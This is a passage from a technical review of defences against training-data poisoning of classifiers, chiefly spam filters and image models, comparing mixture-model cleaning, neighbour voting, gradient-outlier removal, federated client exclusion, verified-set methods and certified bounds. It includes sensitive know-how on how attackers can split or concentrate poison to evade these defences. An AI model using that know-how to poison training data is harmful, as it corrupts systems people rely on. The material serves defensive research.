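| (0, 5000) | 77.3% | 93.9% | 90.1% | 8.9% |
| (0, 6000) | 75.0% | 93.3% | 88.7% | 6.5% |
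| (1000, 1000) | 83.4% | 94.5% | 86.3% | 5.0% |
| (1000, 2000) | 79.2% | 92.8% | 86.8% | 6.3% |
| (2000, 1000) | 78.3% | 94.3% | 88.7% | 5.9% |
| (2000, 2000) | 74.9% | 91.4% | 83.5% | 7.4% |
| (2000, 4000) | 71.4% | 90.0% | 81.1% | 8.1% |
| (4000, 2000) | 71.1% | 87.3% | 81.4% | 11.3% |

The joint defence differs most from the clean-class defence in the (0, 6000) attack, where the clean-class defence left the SVM with an accuracy of 57.0%. By the published rates, the joint defence removed about 1,140 clean emails in this attack, compared with 6,760 for the clean-class defence.

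Large attacks on both classes were still harder to repair than large attacks on one. With 6,000 poisoned emails, the joint defence recovered 90% of the SVM's lost accuracy when all the poison was in the spam set (0, 6000), 78% at (2000, 4000) and 67% at (4000, 2000). It also missed more poison when both sets were attacked. At (2000, 4000), about 1,130 poisoned emails remained after cleaning and made up 6.6% of the training set, down from 25.5%, compared with a remaining share of 4.0% at (0, 6000). This is probably because poison in both sets distorts both models, so neither describes its class clearly.

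The filter can get slightly worse at some steps even as the BIC falls. Li and colleagues tracked SVM accuracy and the number of detected poisoned emails as the defence proceeded against attacks (0, 3000) and (2000, 1000). Both rose quickly at first and then levelled off, with small dips along the way.

### Unequal attacks and their mirror images

The (2000, 4000) and (4000, 2000) attacks harmed the undefended SVM almost equally, but after cleaning, its accuracy was 2.7 points lower under (4000, 2000) than under (2000, 4000). The gap was 3.3 points for logistic regression and 2.3 for the LSTM.

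The smaller attacks suggest that poison in the ham set is easier to clean, although the previous result could suggest the opposite. All three classifiers did better at (2000, 1000) than at (1000, 2000), with the SVM reaching 94.3% and 92.8% respectively.

The defence missed almost the same number of poisoned emails in the two larger attacks, about 1,130 at (2000, 4000) and 1,115 at (4000, 2000), so the detection rates don't explain the gap in accuracy between them. It removed more clean emails at (4000, 2000), about 1,980 compared with 1,415. Those extra losses could account for the lower accuracy there if most of them came from one class, but Li and colleagues don't report false removals or missed poison separately for ham and spam.

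A gap of 2.7 points is too large to come from the choice of 6,000 test emails alone. But the poison and EM's starting point are also random, and the paper gives a single result for each attack with no measure of variation. Repeating each attack with fresh poison and reporting errors by class would show whether the asymmetry is real.

You can't tell which class has more poison from the number of deleted components. In all four unequal two-class attacks, the defence deleted more components from the less poisoned class. At (4000, 2000), for example, it deleted 8 ham components and 11 spam components. The total number of flagged emails is only a rough guide to the size of the attack. It was about 6,280 at (2000, 4000), close to the true 6,000, but about 3,280 at (0, 2000), where only 2,000 emails were poisoned.

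### False alarms on clean data

With no attack, the defence should flag nothing. Li and colleagues write that it flagged 789 clean emails, or 4.5% of the training set. Their results table gives a rate of 1.77%, or about 310 emails. They don't explain the discrepancy.

Either number is a problem for the decision rule, which treats any email changing class as evidence of an attack. A defender who followed it would wrongly conclude that the clean training set was poisoned. Requiring a minimum number of flagged emails would help, but choosing that minimum normally requires clean data. A weak attack could also go unnoticed among the false alarms. At (0, 1000), the defence flagged about 1,325 emails, of which 435 were clean.

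The false alarms did not visibly reduce accuracy, which rose from 95.2% to 96.8% for the SVM. Most of the flagged emails seem to have been hard to classify. An SVM trained on the other clean emails labelled only 58.6% of the flagged ones correctly, a little better than chance.

Li and colleagues also argue that these emails fit both classes about equally well, with average log-likelihoods of −879.77 under ham and −852.88 under spam. This evidence is weaker. Taken literally, a difference of 27 points means an email is nearly 500 billion times more probable under the spam model than under the ham model. Models that treat words as independent exaggerate such ratios, but averaging can also cancel out large differences in opposite directions.

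### Newsgroups and images

Li and colleagues also tested the defence on newsgroup posts sorted by topic, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on two sets of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). They used five classes from each collection and mislabelled examples from one to five of them, choosing each wrong label at random from the other four. The table shows the attacks that mislabelled examples from all five classes. ResNets are neural networks for images.

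| Data | Classifier | Clean accuracy | After attack | After joint defence | Detection rate | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | SVM | 91.7% | 52.8% | 87.4% | 77.6% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | SVM | 96.2% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 82.7% | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.3% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 92.9% | 16.3% |
| STL-10 | ResNet-34 | 90.3% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 80.4% | 0.3% |

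The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy in every case. A rival nearest-neighbour method did slightly better on MNIST, with a setting its designers had chosen using clean data.

In another newsgroup experiment, Li and colleagues raised the poisoning rate as high as 50%. The defence increased accuracy from 83.8% to 94.8% at a rate of 10%, and from 42.2% to 80.7% at 50%. (The caption names ResNet-18 as the classifier, which is odd for text, so it isn't clear which model produced these figures.)

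The 50% result does not show that the defence could handle the same rate in a spam filter. If half the posts under a topic label are poison, spread evenly over four other topics, each wrong topic makes up only 12.5% of the posts, so the correct topic is still four times as common as any other. With only two classes, 50% contamination under both labels would make the labels worthless.

The defence worked less well with many classes. On all 20 newsgroup topics, the strongest attack lowered SVM accuracy from 76.0% to 38.7%, and cleaning brought it back to 63.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of photograph, the defence raised accuracy by only 1.0 to 3.3 points. With poison from all 100 classes, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.6%, well below the clean accuracy of 56.1%. The paper doesn't explain the small gains, but the network misclassifies almost half of all clean images, so it may not separate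 the classes well enough for the mixtures to find the poison.

The defence gave partial protection against one kind of crafted poison. In a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker changed training images in ways people can't see, so that the network would assign particular test images to a chosen class. The attack succeeded 93.0% of the time without the defence and 45.6% with it, so it remains a serious threat. With the defence, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 points, from 90.6%.

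### Features from a poisoned network

Photographs are difficult to group by their raw pixels, so for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 the defender fits the mixtures to features from a neural network. Li and colleagues took these features from the last layer before the output of the victim classifier, the network that the attack had poisoned. (The conference version of *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* describes the network only as "pre-trained".) This approach needs no trusted data, but the false labels can distort the features before cleaning starts. If the network has learned to classify mislabelled cats as dogs, their features may resemble those of dogs.

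To avoid this, the defender can learn features without the labels. Li and colleagues tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. Against the strongest CIFAR-10 attack, these features raised the detection rate from 92.9% to 95.4% and cut the false-removal rate from 16.3% to 7.9%. Accuracy after cleaning rose from 84.2% to 85.9%.

On clean data, the contrastive features had a higher false-removal rate than the ordinary features (9.1% versus 2.7%), and accuracy was 1.2 points lower. A defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack therefore can't be sure which features to use. Contrastive learning also requires training an additional network, which takes much longer.

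### Running time

Li and colleagues timed the method on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Detection and removal took 78 seconds for attack (1000, 1000) on the TREC emails and 315 seconds for a weak attack on CIFAR-10, where training the classifier took 835 seconds. It's unclear whether the detection and removal times include fitting the original mixtures. The newsgroup data took 760 seconds, nearly ten times as long as TREC, despite having far fewer documents and a smaller vocabulary, and Li and colleagues don't explain why.

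The amount of computation grows with the number of components because the defender tries all of them again after every change. At (2000, 4000), the defence revised 25 of the 69 components and deleted 15, which implies more than 2,000 trials. On CIFAR-100, the running time rose from 133 seconds with no attack to 942 seconds with poison from every class, still less than the 1,300 seconds needed to train the classifier on clean data.

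### Which comparisons had significance tests

Li and colleagues tested whether their joint defence's advantage over other defences could be due to chance. They split the newsgroup and CIFAR-10 data sets into five parts each, used each part in turn for testing, and applied a paired t-test to the differences in accuracy. On newsgroups they compared the joint defence with three defences based on nearest neighbours, gradient outliers and gradient shaping. On CIFAR-10 they compared it with two methods that combine the votes of several classifiers.

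With five differences, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of at least 2.13. Every comparison met this threshold except the one with gradient outliers on clean newsgroup data, which reached 2.12. These tests somewhat overstate certainty because any two training sets share about three-quarters of their data.

No significance tests were run on TREC, MNIST or STL-10. The 36-point advantage over the clean-class defence at (0, 6000) is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Smaller differences, including those between unequal attacks and their mirror images, are less certain.

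### Replications and related methods

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or direct successor of the joint defence, so all the results above come from the researchers who designed it. Recent work on accidental label errors uses some of the same ideas.

*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) also fits a separate mixture to each class, to recognise objects in radar images with unreliable labels. Each mixture divides a neural network's losses into a low-loss and a high-loss component. Networks usually learn correctly labelled examples sooner, so a low loss suggests a correct label. The losses differ so much between classes that a single mixture for all of them divides the data imprecisely. This supports modelling each class separately, but the method requires choosing a probability threshold and does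 not check whether a suspect example fits another class better.

*LiNC* (2026) learns a trust score for each training example and uses the scores to sort examples into noisy, ambiguous and clean groups. In early experiments with only two groups, the method changed many correct labels near the boundary between classes. A middle group for doubtful emails might similarly reduce the joint defence's false alarms, although nobody has tested this against an attacker.

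The joint defence may miss poison that belongs to neither class, because it looks for examples that fit another known class better. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) describes an attacker who takes examples from a class the model doesn't know about and gives them a known label. If a group of emails fits both ham and spam badly, moving it would not improve the likelihood, and the lowest BIC might come from leaving it in a component of its own. The defence could also miss the word-stuffed emails of a dictionary attack, since their word frequencies resemble neither ordinary ham nor ordinary spam. Li and colleagues did not test it on such emails.

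## Cleaning by neighbours, gradients, sources or verified examples

The joint mixture defence needs a statistical model that fits every class well. A defender without one can judge a training example by the labels of similar examples, its influence on the trained classifier, its supplier's record, or its similarity to a few examples that a person has checked. None of these methods requires a whole class to be clean, but an uneven split of the poison can weaken all of them.

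### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed correcting labels by a vote among similar examples. For each training example, the defender would:

1. Find the $k$ closest other examples, measuring distance between their features.
2. Work out what share of them carry the most common label.
3. If that share reaches a threshold $\eta$, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1, give the example that label. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

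The defender can repeat this until no label changes. The method treats both classes the same way, but it assumes that most labels in every neighbourhood are correct.

Suppose a ham email is labelled spam, and its ten nearest neighbours are all genuine ham. Each neighbour is also mislabelled with a probability equal to the flip rate of ham (the share of genuine ham labelled spam), which is 31.6% for attack (0, 4000) and 18.8% for attack (2000, 2000).

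| Spam labels among the ten neighbours | Result | Flip rate 31.6% | Flip rate 18.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Email becomes ham | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| 5 | Tie | 11.9% | 2.1% |
| 6 or more | Email stays spam | 6.0% | 0.5% |

A stricter threshold leaves more poison uncorrected. If the defender required eight matching votes, they would correct only 34% of these emails at the higher flip rate and 71% at the lower one.

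The same table applies to ham emails with correct labels. At (0, 4000), the defender would wrongly relabel 6.0% of them as spam, or about 520 emails, even if every tie left the label unchanged. A genuine spam email surrounded by other genuine spam would keep its label, because none of its neighbours has a false label. Unequal poisoning therefore makes it unlikely that mistaken relabelling would affect the two classes about equally, which is what Paudice and colleagues expected.

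Paudice and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer records, images of the digits 1 and 7, and spam, with 100 training examples for each. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and flipped one label at a time, always choosing the most damaging flip. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error of a linear classifier rose to between 2.8 and 6 times its original level. Relabelling brought the error back close to its original level on all three data sets. However, the defender chose $k$ using 100 trusted examples, as many as the training set contained, and a defender with that much clean data could train on it instead. The attacker could flip labels in either class, but the paper doesn't report how many flips were in each.

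### Why splitting the poison helped

Li and colleagues ran the method with ten neighbours on the TREC emails. It found more of the poison when the attacker had split it between the classes:

| Total poison | One-class attack | Detection rate | Two-class attacks | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | (0, 2000) | 81.5% | (1000, 1000) | 90.0% |
| 3,000 | (0, 3000) | 78.6% | (1000, 2000); (2000, 1000) | 85.2%; 90.8% |
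| 4,000 | (0, 4000) | 73.4% | (2000, 2000) | 88.4% |
| 6,000 | (0, 6000) | 57.6% | (2000, 4000); (4000, 2000) | 83.6%; 82.6% |

Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they note that the method fails when a poisoned example has poisoned neighbours. Splitting 4,000 poisoned emails equally between ham and spam lowers the share of ham that is mislabelled from 31.6% to 18.8%, so a mislabelled ham email is less likely to have mostly mislabelled neighbours.

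That can't be the whole explanation, because ham has the same 18.8% flip rate in attack (0, 2000), where the detection rate was only 81.5%. If the method found mislabelled ham equally well at (2000, 2000), it must have found about 95% of the mislabelled spam. On that assumption, about 8 of the 15 points between (0, 4000) and (2000, 2000) come from the lower flip rate of ham, and the other 7 from mislabelled spam being easier to find, perhaps because mass mailings leave many near-copies with correct labels.

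Nearest-neighbour voting found more poison than the joint mixture defence in five of the six two-class attacks, but it flagged more clean emails in all six, and the SVM was always less accurate with voting. At (2000, 2000), the SVM reached 87.9% accuracy with voting and 91.4% with the joint defence. Without an attack, voting lowered the SVM's accuracy from 95.2% to 90.0%.

### How many neighbours, and which features

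The number of neighbours can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues compared $k = 10$ with $k = 3$ on five classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. These are the results for the strongest attack, which lowered the SVM's accuracy to 57.1%:

| | $k = 10$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98.3% | 74.0% |
| False-removal rate | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| SVM accuracy after cleaning | 95.4% | 84.6% |

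With clean data, three neighbours gave slightly better SVM accuracy than ten (96.2% versus 95.6%). Paudice and colleagues also found that small values of $k$ did slightly better against little or no poison, while large values did better against a lot. A defender who doesn't know how strong the attack is therefore doesn't know which $k$ to use.

These digits are also an easier case than spam because the attacker spread the false labels over four other digits, so the right label could win without a majority. With only two classes and a flip rate of 31.6%, three genuine neighbours would be right 76% of the time and ten would be right 82% of the time. An eleventh would rule out ties and raise this to 90%, and 25 would raise it to 97%, if the defender could find that many similar emails.

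An attacker can defeat any choice of $k$ by concentrating the poison. If all 4,000 mislabelled ham emails were invoices and invoices made up 10% of genuine ham, only about 865 invoices would have the right label. About eight in ten invoices would carry the spam label. The defender would leave nearly all the poison in place and relabel about 98% of the correctly labelled invoices as spam. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated examples to future work.

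Distances are also only useful if the features place similar examples close together. For five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, Li and colleagues first used features from the poisoned classifier itself, then the label-free (self-supervised) features from contrastive learning. Under the strongest attack, the change had a large effect:

| | Features from poisoned classifier | Self-supervised features |
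|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| False-removal rate | 44.8% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy after cleaning | 67.5% | 86.5% |

Cleaning with features from the poisoned classifier reduced accuracy below the 74.3% achieved without any defence. When both methods used self-supervised features, voting slightly outperformed the joint mixture defence (85.9%), although the joint defence did better in the four weaker attacks. False labels were not the only source of bad features, since voting on clean images still flagged 46.0% of the data with the classifier's features and 9.0% with the self-supervised ones.

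Nearest-neighbour voting is a reasonable choice against ordinary label flipping when the defender has good features and expects most labels to be correct within every kind of example. It was also faster than the joint defence on the TREC emails, taking 19 seconds compared with 78.

### Removing examples with unusual gradients

A few well-designed examples can do a lot of damage without having wrong labels. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for such examples by their effect on training. The gradient of an example describes how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss on that example. To shift the classifier, poisoned examples need large gradients that point in a similar direction. In the version for classifiers, the defender would:

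1. Train the classifier on all the data.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_i$ of each example and subtract $\bar g$, the average gradient of the examples with the same label.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the resulting gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the score

$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove a fixed share $p$ of each class, starting with the highest scores, then retrain and repeat for a total of $r$ rounds.

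Treating the classes separately improved the results. Ham and spam naturally pull a classifier in opposite directions, and this difference could hide the poison if both classes shared one average. Either class may contain poison, but the method assumes that clean gradients don't vary too strongly in any one direction.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their defence with an SVM on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, using a published attack designed to get past common outlier detectors. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the SVM's error was at most 7.3% with their defence and 13.4% to 20.5% with the alternatives they tried. Without an attack, the error was 3%.

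With 3% poison, the worst error rose to 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks at this level caused most of the high errors. The SVM had initially classified some of their poison correctly, so those examples had zero gradients and low scores. They stood out only after the defender had removed other poison. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases.

### One removal quota for two unequal classes

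The defender has to decide in advance how much to remove. In the spam experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues set the share for each round as

$$p = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{\min(n_+, n_-)}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{r}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples with each label, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned, which the defender must guess. The formula allows for all the poison being in the smaller class.

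With that allowance, the defender loses few clean emails when there is little poison. With 3% poison and equal classes, the defender removes about 6% of each class. Against attack (2000, 4000), the defender loses a great many clean emails, even when they know the true total of 6,000 poisoned emails. The table shows what different quotas, added up over all rounds, would remove if every poisoned email scored higher than every clean one.

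| Total quota | Clean emails removed | Poisoned emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5% of each class (poisoned share of the whole set) | 720 | 720 |
| 31.2% of each class (the higher contamination rate) | 1,320 | 0 |
| 56.3% of each class (the formula above) | 7,230 | 0 |
| 18.8% of ham-labelled, 31.2% of spam-labelled | 0 | 0 |

The formula would discard 41% of the clean emails. Only separate quotas avoid both kinds of error, but to set them the defender needs the two contamination rates, which can't be read from the gradient scores.

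Li and colleagues gave Sever the true share of poisoned data in their experiments, which a real defender wouldn't know. Against the strongest MNIST attack, Sever raised the SVM's accuracy to 92.4%, close to the joint defence's 94.4%. It did much worse on newsgroup posts, where it found 49% of the poison and raised accuracy from 52.8% to 66.0%, compared with 87.4% for the joint defence. Sever may handle random label flips poorly because different kinds of mislabelled post pull the classifier in different directions.

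Li and colleagues didn't run Sever on the TREC emails because they found that decomposing a gradient matrix of about 20,000 by 60,000 entries took too much computation, so its performance in those unequal spam attacks is unknown. Sever needs only the strongest direction in the matrix, so a less computationally demanding implementation might be practical. For now, Sever is best suited to linear classifiers when the amount of crafted poison is small and there is a reliable upper limit on the poisoned share.

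### Excluding a whole source

If the defender knows who supplied each example, they can combine evidence from everything a source has contributed. This is especially useful in federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends it to a server, which averages the copies. The server never sees the labels, so it can't correct them, but it can exclude clients.

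Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, designed a method for detecting clients that flip labels. In each round:

1. Every client tests the current shared model on its own labelled data. For each class, it reports how many examples it has and how many the model classified correctly.
2. The server pools these reports, giving more weight to trusted clients, to estimate the model's accuracy on each class.
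3. The server calculates the accuracy it would expect from each client's mix of classes. A client that reports much less than expected loses trust.
4. The server checks whether each client's change to the final layer of the model points in a very different direction from the median change.
5. A client gets a flag for very low trust or an unusual direction. After six flags the server excludes it, up to a limit of 40% of all clients.

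Suppose a shared spam filter correctly classifies 95% of ham and 80% of spam. An honest client whose mail is 90% spam should report an accuracy of $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 81.5\%$. That is lower than a client with mostly ham would report, but it matches the expected value for this client's mix of mail. If the same client swapped all its labels, it would appear to have 90% ham and an expected accuracy of 93.5%, but the filter's output would match only 18.5% of its labels, a shortfall of 75 points.

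In the main CIFAR-10 test, 8 of 20 clients flipped all their labels, swapping the ten classes in pairs so that both classes in each pair contained poison. The honest and malicious clients had moderately different mixes of classes. Plain averaging gave 44.2% accuracy, and AntiFLipper raised this to 72.0%. The best of six other methods reached 69.2%, using 100 clean images on the server. In all three runs, AntiFLipper excluded no honest clients and every attacker, by round 15 of 100 on average. On MNIST, with 40 attackers among 100 clients, AntiFLipper raised accuracy from about 50% to 98.7%.

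Rahman and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the direction check alone was as accurate as the full method (72.2%). The adjustment for class mix mattered when clients held very different classes. With no attackers, a version that used unadjusted accuracy excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. The full method excluded none, although its accuracy of 54.3% was below the 57.6% from plain averaging.

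An attacker can lie in the reports by testing the model on the original, correct labels. The direction check still exposed every attacker when the clients' class mixes differed moderately, but when they differed severely, AntiFLipper found only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs and was no more accurate (43.1%) than plain averaging (43.8%). Under severe differences, honest clients make very different changes to the model, so an unusual direction is weak evidence of an attack. A few attackers may also supply most of the examples of a class, in which case their reports largely determine the accuracy the server expects.

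Unequal poisoning can create the same difficulty even if attackers honestly report the filter's accuracy on their flipped labels. In the spam example, suppose attackers supply 60% of the examples labelled ham, and the server trusts all clients equally. Its estimate of the filter's accuracy on ham would drop from 95% to $0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 50\%$. An attacker who reported 20% would then be 30 points below the server's estimate instead of 75. The effect depends on the attackers' share of the examples under each label, which can be much higher than their share of clients.

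Excluding a source also discards its good data. When attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper still caught every attacker, but the model was slightly less accurate than with plain averaging (72.1% versus 73.6%). Excluding sources therefore makes most sense when bad sources supply mostly bad labels and each contributes enough examples to judge. A spam filter could compare user accounts in a similar way, but an attacker with a million hijacked accounts might cast only one vote from each, leaving the defender little evidence about any one account.

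### What a small verified set can do

The simplest use for checked examples is to measure contamination directly. If a person correctly checks 100 randomly chosen emails under each label during attack (2000, 4000), the estimated contamination rates will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true rate for ham and 9 for spam. The defender could use these estimates to set separate quotas for Sever. Unlike the statistical estimates from mixed labels, this method works even if the attacker deliberately chose which emails to mislabel. The checker must still recognise poison, which is harder for crafted emails with correct labels.

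A defender can also use a verified set to learn what normal examples look like. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) trained a separate outlier detector for each class on trusted data. The defender then removes any new example that lies too far from the trusted examples with the same label. In a spam test with 20% crafted poison, this reduced the error from 19.5% to 11.4%, close to the 11.2% without an attack. But the defender had 200 trusted emails, as many as in the clean training set. Paudice and colleagues also found flipped labels much harder to detect than crafted examples, and warned that an attacker who corrupts the trusted data can poison the detectors too. Because each class has its own detector, an attacker could protect the poison under one label by corrupting only that label's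 trusted examples.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, get by with far fewer examples by including some that an expert has confirmed as poison. Their default set for CIFAR-10 contains 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. They first train a neural network on a different set of photographs to place images of the same class close together. They then compare every unverified training image $i$ with the verified set $G$:

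$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is verified poison and 0 if it is verified clean. The network learns $\tau$ in training, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender removes image $i$ if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

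Han and colleagues tested SAGE on attacks that subtly alter images but leave the labels correct. In the targeted attacks, the attacker wanted the classifier to mislabel one particular image, and poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, while removing no more than 2% of the training data. The attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, fell to at most 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poison, but the success rate fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE was less effective against four backdoors, reducing their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

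The choice of clean images mattered more than their number. With clean examples from every class, two verified poisons were usually enough, and the method wrongly removed about 200 clean images. With randomly chosen clean examples, it needed about five verified poisons and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images. (The main results imply 347 to 505 wrong removals for the same attacks, so the figure of 200 may be too low.)

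### Verified examples under two labels

In each of Han and colleagues' tests of SAGE, all the poison, including the verified examples, had the same label. If a defender verified two randomly chosen poisons from attack (2000, 4000), there would be a 56% chance that both had the same label, leaving the defender with no verified example of poison with the other label.

Label flipping raises a more basic problem, because SAGE's formula ignores an example's label. A ham email labelled spam is poison, but its contents look like those of a correctly labelled ham email. With both classes poisoned, the verified poisons and the verified clean examples would each include genuine ham and genuine spam, so the scores would be of little help in finding the wrong labels.

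The obvious remedy is to compare each email only with verified emails that carry the same label. A spam-labelled email that resembled verified mislabelled ham would then get a high score, regardless of what the ham-labelled set contained. At the poisoning rates in attack (2000, 4000), a checker would need to read, on average, about 11 ham-labelled and 6 spam-labelled emails to find two poisoned ones under each label. Nobody has reported testing SAGE with this change.

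Finding verified poison would be much harder in the settings that Han and colleagues studied. When 1% of the training images are poisoned, an inspector has to check about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. They also cite an earlier study, Meta-Sift, in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, the inspector would have to check more than 1,400 images, so assembling the 22-image set may take a lot of work even though the set is small.

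Two mistakes among the 20 images marked as clean could hide all the remaining poison. Suppose the remaining poison resembles every poisoned image in the verified set equally closely. If the checker correctly identifies two poisoned images but marks a third as clean, a poisoned training image can score at most $2/3$, so the defender may still remove it. If the checker marks two others as clean instead of one, the maximum falls to $2/4$, and even a slight resemblance to the genuinely clean images pushes the score below the threshold.

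Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a corrupted verified set. According to them, Meta-Sift found that five defences relying on clean reference sets failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One did worse than a random baseline after a single poisoned image entered its set of 100.

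## Training and guarantees that limit the remaining damage

None of the cleaning methods removed all the poison. After attack (2000, 4000), for example, the joint mixture defence left about 1,130 poisoned emails in the training set. The defender can try to train a classifier that the remaining emails affect less. For some training methods, the defender can also calculate a certificate, which is a proven limit on the damage.

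### Limiting the pull of each example

Gradient shaping weakens the pull of the large gradients that poisoned examples tend to have. At each training step, the defender shortens any gradient $g$ that is longer than a limit $C$:

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Li and colleagues limited the length of each example's gradient to 2.0, so a gradient of length 10 would shrink to 2 and a gradient of length 1 would stay the same. The defender then adds random noise to the combined gradient, which further obscures the influence of any single example. The defender doesn't have to decide which emails are poisoned or which class is clean.

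The table shows some of their results on the TREC emails.

| Attack (h, s) | SVM, no defence | SVM, shaping | Logistic regression, no defence | Logistic regression, shaping | LSTM, no defence | LSTM, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 83.4% |
| (0, 2000) | 84.6% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 81.2% |
| (0, 4000) | 79.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
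| (0, 5000) | 77.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 71.0% | 81.6% | 71.5% |
| (0, 6000) | 75.0% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 66.6% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| (2000, 2000) | 74.9% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 88.0% | 85.2% | 82.1% |
| (2000, 4000) | 71.4% | 81.6% | 75.9% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| (4000, 2000) | 71.1% | 77.1% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 79.9% | 79.5% |

Gradient shaping helped the SVM and logistic regression in all six two-class attacks. It did worse than no defence when the attacker put 5,000 or 6,000 ham emails in the spam set. The LSTM was less accurate with shaping in every test, even with clean data. Li and colleagues suggest that the settings may be the cause, since other researchers had chosen them for logistic regression, and a defender with no clean data has no good way to choose new ones.

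The paper doesn't explain why shaping coped better with two-class attacks. One possibility is that clipping gives every badly misclassified email about the same influence, so the number of emails with each label matters more. At (0, 6000), 63% of the training emails are labelled spam, compared with 55% at (2000, 4000). A filter that predicted the more common label too often would block a lot of ham, which could produce an accuracy of 63%.

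Results on other data were also mixed. Shaping raised the SVM's accuracy from 52.8% to 76.5% under the strongest newsgroup attack, but lowered a neural network's accuracy from 74.3% to 68.5% under the strongest CIFAR-10 attack. Shaping was slow, taking 2,763 seconds under the weakest CIFAR-10 attack, compared with 835 for ordinary training.

### Training against flipped labels

Another approach is to practise on flipped labels during training. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, developed a method of this kind for SVMs. An SVM gives each training example a weight, which is zero for most examples and positive for the few that determine the decision boundary. In each round, the defender:

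1. Ranks the training examples by weight and takes a fixed number from the top.
2. Flips the labels of a few of these, chosen at random.
3. Adjusts all the weights by one small step to suit the changed labels.

The next round starts again from the original labels. The classifier gradually depends less on any small set of influential labels. If some of those labels are already wrong, the training also offsets part of the damage, according to Bal and colleagues. This is likely because mislabelled emails often end up on the wrong side of the boundary, where an SVM gives them the highest possible weight. The method therefore often picks them and flips their labels, which restores the correct ones for that round.

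Bal and colleagues report that as more labels were flipped, their classifier stayed more accurate than the alternatives, including RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews.

Their simulated attacker chooses examples by weight alone, so it can flip labels in both directions. But a single budget covers all the flips, and the method doesn't fix how they are split between the classes. In this type of SVM, the weights in each class must add up to the same total. If 300 ham emails and 100 spam emails have positive weights, the average spam weight is three times the average ham weight, and most of the flips may fall on spam. A defender who expects an attack like (2000, 4000) would want to set the number of flips for each class separately.

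Bal and colleagues also prove that the training converges if it starts close enough to a stable solution and takes small enough steps. The proof doesn't bound how much an attacker can reduce accuracy.

### A bound for outlier removal

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found such a limit for defenders who first remove outliers and then train a classifier with a convex loss, such as an SVM. The attacker adds poison equal to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ clean examples. The filter lets through only examples in an allowed region $F$. The bound is approximately

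$$\text{loss after attack} \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $L(\theta; D)$ is the total loss of classifier $\theta$ on the clean data $D$, and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is its loss on one example.

For any fixed classifier $\theta$, the total loss on the clean and poisoned data together is at most its clean loss plus the worst possible loss on every poisoned example. Training minimizes total loss, so the trained classifier's total loss is no higher than $\theta$'s. Because losses are never negative, the trained classifier's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed $\theta$'s total loss either.

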